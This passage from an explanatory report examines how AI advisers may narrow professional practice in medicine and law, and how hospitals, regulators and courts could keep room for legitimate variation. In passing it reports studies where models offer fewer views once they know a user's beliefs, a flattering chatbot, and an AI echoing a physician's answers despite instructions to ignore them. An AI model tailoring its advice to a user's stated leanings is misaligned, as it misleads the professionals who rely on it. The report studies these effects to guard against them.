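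The second concerns groups within the population. Suppose 80 percent of patients who live far from a radiation clinic want a mastectomy, compared with 20 percent of those who live nearby, and the two groups are the same size. A model that reversed the two rates would still recommend mastectomy half the time overall, which exactly matches the share of all patients who want one.

### Tests on health questions

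*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) presents the first large test of pluralism in health, with 13,601 short descriptions of situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. The test has a separate part for each form of pluralism. The Overton part pairs each situation with the values that an answer should cover. For refusing a vaccination, these are health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. Software then estimates what share of those values the answer covers.

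Later researchers tried more elaborate methods on the same test. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) had a model answer in several roles. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead changed a model's internal activity. The system picks the six most relevant values from a list of 31, pushes the model toward each value in turn to get a separate comment, and has a main model combine the comments. The table averages the published results for the seven models that Shetty's and Zheng's teams both tested.

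| Method | Average share of values covered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 27% |
| Combining comments from models trained on different communities' views | 20% |
| Answering in several roles | 30% |
| Instruction to be pluralistic | 31% |
| Steering the model's internal activity toward each value | 36% |

A simple instruction did better than the multi-model system and slightly better than role-playing. The most complex method gained another 5 percentage points but still missed nearly two thirds of the values. All these models are old, and current ones might do much better.

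Training models specifically to give a range of views has produced larger gains. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded a small model for covering the views in a reference list and for not repeating itself. On their own test, which deals with social situations in general, training raised the share of listed views the model covered from 17 to 47 percent. Without this training, the model covered 27 percent when told to give several perspectives.

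Wu and Bodhwani argue that coverage means little without validity, the share of a model's stated views that people hold or consider defensible. An answer that lists both accepted operations and three useless ones has perfect coverage but 40 percent validity. The reward that Fu and colleagues used has no term for validity, so adding a distinct view that nobody holds does not lower a model's reward.

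One medical situation in *VITAL* is "donating a kidney when i have only one". Shetty and colleagues credit one answer with better coverage because it discusses access to healthcare, cultural and religious beliefs, and respect for other perspectives. The other answer, which recommends getting professional medical advice, is more useful because no responsible surgeon would remove a living donor's only kidney. The test was designed to measure whether answers reflect the public's values, and a high score does not show that a model can tell accepted treatments from unacceptable ones.

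Models also show a limited range in tests that start from people's own views. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,208 Americans about 60 questions and scored eight models on how well they covered the range of views. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 is complete coverage. Developers can't easily use AI for this scoring without checking it against people, because *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that leading models overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a text contains.

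Models may offer a narrower range of answers just when a practitioner needs a wider one. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views when they were given the user's beliefs. A surgeon who mentions that she is leaning toward a mastectomy may therefore read less about lumpectomy than one who asks a neutral question. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a flattering chatbot preserved the differences between people, but it could still leave each person less aware of the alternatives.

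### What developers want, and what tests show

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants the model to support users' independent thinking and give balanced information on contested questions. It reasons that a model with so many users could influence society far more than one person promoting the same opinions. Anthropic also rejects false balance, and wants Claude to be reticent mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Those conditions resemble the two sources of legitimate variation, fit and unsettled evidence.

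OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency and honesty. The Model Spec treats a user's instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what the user values. An earlier version, from February 2025, asked models to describe the significant views fairly when a topic has several. Relying on instructions works well when a surgeon asks for a comparison, but a request for help with a mastectomy doesn't show whether the surgeon has considered alternatives.

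These documents state aims, but none of the benchmarks above tests whether deployed models meet them for professionals. Such a test would need cases with more than one accepted treatment, and experts to identify the unacceptable treatments. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies up to October 2026 that met their criteria for testing Overton pluralism, and all four used a general population as the standard, not a particular group within it.

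The closest evidence comes from Landon and colleagues, who gave four hospital dilemmas to six AI products. None of the answers mentioned that the question was open. Those products are older than the two companies' current documents, so the results don't show how well newer models follow those documents.

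## Keeping room for different practice in workplaces and law

A hospital or law firm usually can't retrain the model it uses, but it decides when practitioners see a recommendation, how many options and advisers they see, and what they must do if they disagree. Courts, regulators and insurers also make it easier or harder for practitioners to disagree.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A practitioner who commits to an answer before reading the AI's keeps her judgment independent, at least until she revises it. Her employer also gets a record of what she would have done alone, which is hard to recover once everyone uses the tool.

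Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared using AI before and after judging a case, with 70 American physicians and a customized version of GPT-4. Physicians who read the AI's analysis of a written case before answering scored 85 percent. Those who answered first and then revised scored 82 percent, up from 75 percent before they saw any AI output. The 3-point gap could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Judging first may therefore lower accuracy somewhat when the AI is good, and this one did about as well alone as either group of physicians. Judging first also took about a minute and a half longer per case among physicians who followed the instructions. The trial didn't measure how much the physicians' choices differed, so it can't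 show whether judging first preserves variety.

The physician's answer can also influence the AI's. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the tool along with the case. Everett and colleagues later checked 29 of these cases. In 14 of them, all three of the physician's diagnoses reappeared in the AI's supposedly independent list, despite instructions to disregard the physician's answers. When the AI went first, this happened in 1 of 29 cases. A doctor who shows the AI her answer before it gives its own may learn very little from its agreement. Software could prevent this by withholding her answer until the model has produced its own.

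*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a similar rule for accountants. The screen would hide the AI's output until the accountant has recorded an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100 percent. Nobody has tested the protocol on working accountants, and the paper leaves open whether recording an estimate first reduces harmful reliance on the AI or makes accountants stick with a wrong first answer.

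Some practitioners already choose to work this way. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 German doctors training in general practice, nine of whom used AI to check an assessment they had already formed. One explained that a practice, unlike a hospital, has no senior physician to call. Three admitted that AI had strongly influenced them, so the habit may not last unless software enforces it.

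In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a stricter arrangement in which the practitioner and the AI judge the case separately, and she never sees its advice. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues simulated this with more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The arrangement was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. People who received correct advice that contradicted their own answer adopted it only 34 percent of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker sided with a correct AI 71 percent of the time.

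The arrangement needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task. Compared with ordinary advice, it did about 10 points better when the AI was right, which was 77 percent of the time, and about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong. If those two effects stayed the same, the advantage would disappear for an AI that was right only about 53 percent of the time.

This method suits questions with a right answer, but it would quickly narrow practice on open ones. Suppose 60 percent of doctors favor treatment A, 40 percent favor B, and the AI always chooses A. A patient gets B only if two doctors in a row choose it, which happens 16 percent of the time. A treatment with 20 percent support would fall to 4 percent, even though every doctor judged independently.

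### Listing several options

An employer can also require the software to show more than one acceptable option. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, tested such lists on 402 American physicians, without any AI. In one scenario, a patient with back pain asked for more oxycodone, an opioid, and an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. When the alert listed one drug, 30.5 percent of physicians switched, compared with 56.4 percent when it listed two or more. Three or four alternatives worked no better than two.

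Across both scenarios in the trial, the share choosing an alternative rose from 44 to 62 percent. In an earlier experiment by Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir, by contrast, a second alternative made physicians more likely to stay with the existing plan. The new result suggests that a short list can help readers depart from a habit without overwhelming them.

A list doesn't necessarily make practice more varied, though. If all the anti-inflammatory drugs count as one choice, longer lists brought physicians in the opioid scenario closer to an even split, and the chance that two of them agreed fell from 58 to 51 percent. In the other scenario, physicians decided whether to try a new drug alongside a referral for hip surgery. Most already chose referral alone with the shorter lists, and longer lists raised the chance of agreement from 51 to 56 percent.

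Altinger and colleagues deliberately listed drugs with similar risks and benefits. They suggest that physicians may have grouped these drugs and read several entries of one kind as an implicit recommendation. They also cite research in which physicians became 11 percentage points less likely to choose aggressive treatments when those treatments shared one line and the preferred ones each had their own. A menu of lumpectomy, mastectomy and mastectomy with reconstruction could therefore tilt surgeons toward mastectomy, even though every entry is acceptable. Giving each approach one line and varying the order would be fairer.

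Lists of options that differ more widely have performed less well. In the sepsis experiment with 228 physicians, they did no better than a single recommendation. Patients may benefit from such lists more than physicians do. NeuRA's *People with back pain want choices and facts* reports a randomized trial in which a one-page sheet of evidence-based options prepared patients for decisions better than a sheet of advice did.

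American regulation encouraged clinical software to list several options, then partly relaxed that pressure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the law exempts some software that only supports a clinician's decision. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that the agency's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. Covington's *What FDA guidance means for the future of health software* (2026) reports the main complaint, that developers had to add artificial options even where guidelines clearly supported one treatment. In January 2026 the agency said it would generally not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption.

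The new policy roughly follows the distinction between settled and unsettled questions, but it also gives developers who want to show one answer a reason to describe a question as settled. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is nonbinding, and Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency could stop tolerating single-answer software, because it still considers that software outside the exemption.

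Software can also help without recommending anything. Sivaraman and colleagues showed 25 physicians eight kinds of information about sepsis patients, including unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done. They concluded that such support should focus on tasks with high variability and discretion. A doctor who saw that colleagues were divided would know that the question was open. But if the display showed 80 percent of them choosing one treatment, the rest might choose it too.

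### Consulting several AIs

A workplace might instead subscribe to several AI products and show practitioners all their answers. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 260 members of the public in Japan. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. They then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70 percent of the time, and could change their answers.

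Three AIs led to better decisions than one on two of the three tasks. When predicting income, participants were right 70.6 percent of the time with one AI and 73.7 percent with three. Five AIs brought no further benefit. Agreement among the AIs had a larger effect than their number. Participants who had correctly predicted someone's income kept their answer 60 percent of the time when two of three AIs were wrong, but only 21 percent of the time when all three were. The other tasks showed the same pattern. When a panel of five split 3 to 2, participants were no more accurate than before they read the advice.

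Tsuchiya and Baba chose AIs that would disagree on individual cases, but buying from several vendors may not achieve that. In the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors overlap so much that three models count as only about 1.4 independent advisers. A practitioner who consults all three will often face the kind of unanimous mistake that led participants to abandon correct answers. Two products may even run on the same model. Using several vendors can still add variety on evenly divided questions, where the products that Landon and colleagues tested often disagreed.

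Giving each practitioner a different adviser might work better than giving everyone the same panel. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 people who judge in turn whether a news story is true. Each person has a private impression that is right 70 percent of the time, and sees an AI verdict and all the earlier judgments. If everyone sees the same verdict and trusts it at least as much as their own impression, the first person repeats it and everyone else follows. All 60 people then agree, but their judgments add no evidence to the AI's verdict.

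Lu and colleagues then simulated a crowd in which 40 percent of people trusted the AI too much and the rest trusted it too little. The crowd reached the truth 85 percent of the time when everyone shared one AI that was right 85 percent of the time, and 99 percent of the time when each person got a separate AI verdict. They also tried calling in an expert whenever the crowd was slow to settle. This helped less, because people who trusted the AI too much settled quickly, so the expert was called in for only 13 percent of the simulations. When the shared AI was wrong, expert review raised the crowd's chance of correcting it only from 19 to 31 percent.

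The gain from separate verdicts depends on their independence. Sixty advisers with unrelated errors would provide a great deal of evidence, but no market supplies them. A news story also differs from an open professional question because it is either true or false. On an open question, different advisers would lead to different decisions, but the profession would learn from those decisions only if someone compared the results.

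### Planned variation

The most reliable way to compare treatments is to assign them at random, and researchers can do this within ordinary care. In March 2020, British researchers began the RECOVERY trial, which randomly assigned hospital patients with COVID-19 either to usual care or to usual care plus one of several drugs. Doctors entered a few details online, and the researchers took much of the follow-up data from existing records. If a doctor thought a drug was clearly right or clearly wrong for a patient, that patient stayed out of the comparison.

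By June the trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Within 28 days, 22.9 percent of patients given the drug had died, compared with 25.7 percent of those not given it. Among patients on ventilators, the death rates were 29.3 and 41.4 percent. Early on, the World Health Organization had advised against routine steroids outside trials, so an AI that repeated expert guidance that spring would have steered doctors away from the better treatment.

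REMAP-CAP, an international trial for intensive-care patients with pneumonia, can randomly assign a patient's treatment in several categories at once, such as steroids and antibiotics. As results come in, new patients become more likely to be assigned the treatments that are doing better. Fewer patients therefore get the worse treatment, but the method requires outcomes that are known quickly.

Clinical equipoise makes random assignment acceptable to doctors, but patients have their own reasons to care how their treatment is chosen. In RECOVERY, patients gave consent, or a representative did if the patient was too ill. REMAP-CAP has used delayed consent for some treatments where local law allows it, because a critically ill patient may need treatment before anyone can discuss a trial. Supporters of simpler consent argue that a patient who stays out of the trial will get one of the same treatments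 anyway, depending on which doctor is on duty.

SUPPORT, an American trial with about 1,300 premature babies, showed the limits of that argument. It compared two target ranges for blood oxygen, both within normal practice. More babies died with the lower target, and more developed severe eye disease with the higher one. In 2013 federal regulators concluded that the consent forms had not adequately explained these risks. Two accepted practices can still differ in ways that matter greatly to a family. Random assignment is easiest to justify when the patient has heard about both options and has no preference.

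An AI assistant could offer this choice when a doctor asks for advice. A research team would first obtain ethical approval and specify the two treatments and which patients are eligible. For an eligible patient, the assistant would describe both treatments and ask whether the doctor or the patient has a reason to prefer one. If either does, they choose, and the software records the reason. If neither does and the patient consents, a separate program picks the treatment at random, and the hospital's records later supply the outcome. The language model shouldn't make the random pick, because its answer can depend on how the doctor describes the patient.

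No published trial appears to have used an AI assistant in this way, but ordinary records software has already done most of what the assistant would do. The US Department of Veterans Affairs used its records system to compare two common blood pressure drugs in 13,523 patients, and reported in 2022 that neither was significantly better at preventing heart attacks, strokes and similar events. In another trial, the department randomly assigned 19 clinics to one of two accepted approaches to back pain, so all the clinicians in a clinic followed the same approach.

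Hospitals could randomize AI defaults by clinic too. When it is unclear which of two treatments is better, half the clinics would see treatment A listed first and the other half would see treatment B first. Doctors could still choose either. Because defaults influence choices, researchers could compare the two groups of clinics to learn about the treatments, as they do with doctors who have different preferences. This would steer patients toward a treatment at random, so it would need the same ethical review as any other trial.

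### Liability for departing from AI advice

A practitioner may have good reason to reject AI advice and still worry about how rejecting it will look if the client is harmed. Three of the 20 health professionals interviewed for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* raised this concern, while two thought AI might help by recording the reasons for a decision.

Courts have decided too few cases about medical AI to show how they will treat such departures, so researchers use hypothetical cases. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) described a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after a doctor gave her either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended one of the two doses. 1,202 American adults rated how reasonable the doctor's decision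 was, from 1 to 7. The table gives their average ratings.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended that dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised ratings by 0.42 points for either dose. German physicians, whose colleagues serve as expert witnesses in German courts, also gave a lower rating to a doctor who rejected standard advice (5.31) than to one who accepted it (6.03).

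Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability need not discourage doctors from using AI, and that doctors keep their discretion when the AI recommends something nonstandard, since accepting and rejecting such advice got similar ratings. But if two treatments are equally respectable and the AI recommends one, doctors who choose it gain some legal protection and those who choose the other lose some. The respectable-minority rule could still protect the second group, unless the AI's influence makes that group too small. However, the experiment didn't test two equally accepted treatments, and every average rating was on the favorable side of the scale.

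The order of work also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75 percent found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result available, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, that practices face a trade-off between longer reading times and lower liability. AJMC also notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the problem too.

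Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong can also protect doctors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same group, in which half the jurors sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. That fell to a third when jurors learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Without such protection, doctors may find it safest to act on every warning. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, warned that patients then bear the anxiety, discomfort and expense of unnecessary tests.

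Professional guidance leaves responsibility with the practitioner. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that a doctor who departs from an AI recommendation should document why. It also warned that following a recommendation without an independent rationale might not meet the standard of care. That year, the American Bar Association told lawyers that they may not leave tasks requiring professional judgment entirely to AI. Both positions allow practitioners to depart from AI advice, but having to document the reasons can discourage a busy doctor from disagreeing if it means writing a paragraph when agreeing takes only a click.

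Quality scores can penalize doctors for departing from standard practice even when nobody sues. Medicare's sepsis measure, SEP-1, gives a hospital credit for a patient only if staff complete every required step. For many patients with low blood pressure, one step is a fixed dose of fluid, 30 milliliters per kilogram of body weight. The rules now accept a smaller amount if the doctor documents a reason, such as heart failure. Britain's payment scheme for general practices similarly lets them leave patients out of their scores if the patients decline a treatment or can't safely have it. Such exceptions protect sensible departures but can also hide poor care, so auditors need to check a sample of them. If a hospital scored doctors on how often they followed its AI, the score would have no such exceptions, and even the best overrides would count as failures.

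### A monitoring plan for one hospital

Suppose a hospital with 40 doctors who treat about 800 sepsis patients a year is about to give them an AI adviser. The hospital wants the doctors to converge on settled questions and keep comparing options on unsettled ones.

Before the launch, all 40 doctors decide the same 12 written cases, and the hospital calculates the share choosing each option. Written cases let every doctor judge the same patient, which real admissions don't. Some cases come in pairs that differ only in what the patient wants, so the hospital can tell whether doctors are still responding to patients' wishes. The doctors decide similar cases again after six and twelve months. The hospital also introduces the adviser to a randomly chosen half of its teams first. The adviser's effect should appear first on those teams, whereas a new guideline would change practice on every team.

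Next, a panel of doctors sorts the decisions the adviser will cover. The panel includes someone who uses each main approach. It works without seeing the AI's answers, so that the model's default doesn't determine which decisions count as settled.

| Decision | Status | What the adviser shows | What the hospital hopes to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a drug to which the patient has a severe allergy | Settled | One clear warning | Near-complete agreement |
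| Fluids first or an early vasopressor in sepsis | Unsettled evidence | Both plans, with reasons, and any open trial | Both in use, with recorded results |
| Intensive treatment or comfort care near the end of life | Patient's preference | Both plans, with questions to ask the patient | Care that matches informed wishes |

On settled questions, an AI adviser can catch mistakes. Penda Health, a clinic network, tailored its AI Consult tool to Kenyan guidelines and its own protocols. The tool starts automatically at points such as diagnosis and treatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors than those without it.

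Some decisions are settled only in part. *Algorithm-guided treatment for major depressive disorder versus treatment as usual* (2026), a review of randomized trials, found that patients with depression did better when doctors followed a set treatment algorithm than with usual care, though the certainty of the evidence is moderate at best. A clinic might therefore standardize how often doctors measure symptoms and reconsider a prescription, but let them choose which of several similar drugs to try first.

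The panel repeats the sorting every year, because settled questions can reopen. Beta-blockers after a heart attack were a standard example of effective care in 2002. In 2024, the REDUCE-AMI trial found no significant benefit from them in 5,020 patients whose hearts still pumped normally.

Once the adviser is running, each doctor records a provisional plan before seeing its answer and a final plan afterward. If she overrides the advice, she picks a reason, such as the patient's wishes, a fact the AI didn't have, what the ward can provide or a different reading of the evidence. The software asks for a reason just as often when she accepts the advice, so that agreeing isn't the easier option. The hospital links each decision to what happened to the patient over the next 30 days. Reviewers then read a random sample of cases where doctors accepted the advice and cases where they overrode it, without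 knowing which were which. This is because patients whose doctors overrode the advice will often be unusual, so a raw comparison of outcomes would mislead.

The log creates a legal risk, because a patient's lawyer may be able to obtain it. The hospital should find out beforehand how the law protects such records, and should keep them out of individual performance reviews. Otherwise doctors will learn to enter whatever provisional plan they expect the AI to support.

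Suppose that before the launch, doctors chose fluids first for 60 percent of sepsis patients and an early vasopressor for 40 percent. The hospital will hold a review if the less common plan falls below half its original share, or 20 percent, in any quarter. It treats about 200 sepsis patients a quarter, or five per doctor. If half the variation in these decisions lies between doctors, a fall from 40 to 20 percent is about 2.6 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.

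In the first quarter after the launch, the provisional plans still split 60 to 40, but the final plans split 85 to 15. The chance that two randomly chosen decisions agree has risen from 52 to 75 percent, which meets the trigger. Because the log records both plans, the hospital can see that the change came after doctors read the advice. If the provisional plans had also moved to 85 to 15, doctors would have made the AI's default their habit, and asking them to judge first would no longer protect the alternative.

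The reviewers then check whether new evidence or a change in the patients explains the shift. If a good trial has favored fluids, they move the question to the settled list. If nothing but the AI's advice explains the shift, the hospital can have the AI show both plans in varying order, or join a trial that assigns them at random. Settled questions instead need a review when agreement fails to rise, and an immediate one when several doctors make the same mistake by following the AI. Several overrides for the same reason should also prompt a review, since the doctors may have noticed something the panel missed.

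The hospital can't find out alone, in any reasonable time, which sepsis plan is better. To have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference in success rates, it would need about four years of records at a 60 to 40 split between the plans and more than seven years at 85 to 15. It should pool its log with those of other hospitals, and ideally they would agree on a randomized trial while their doctors still disagree.
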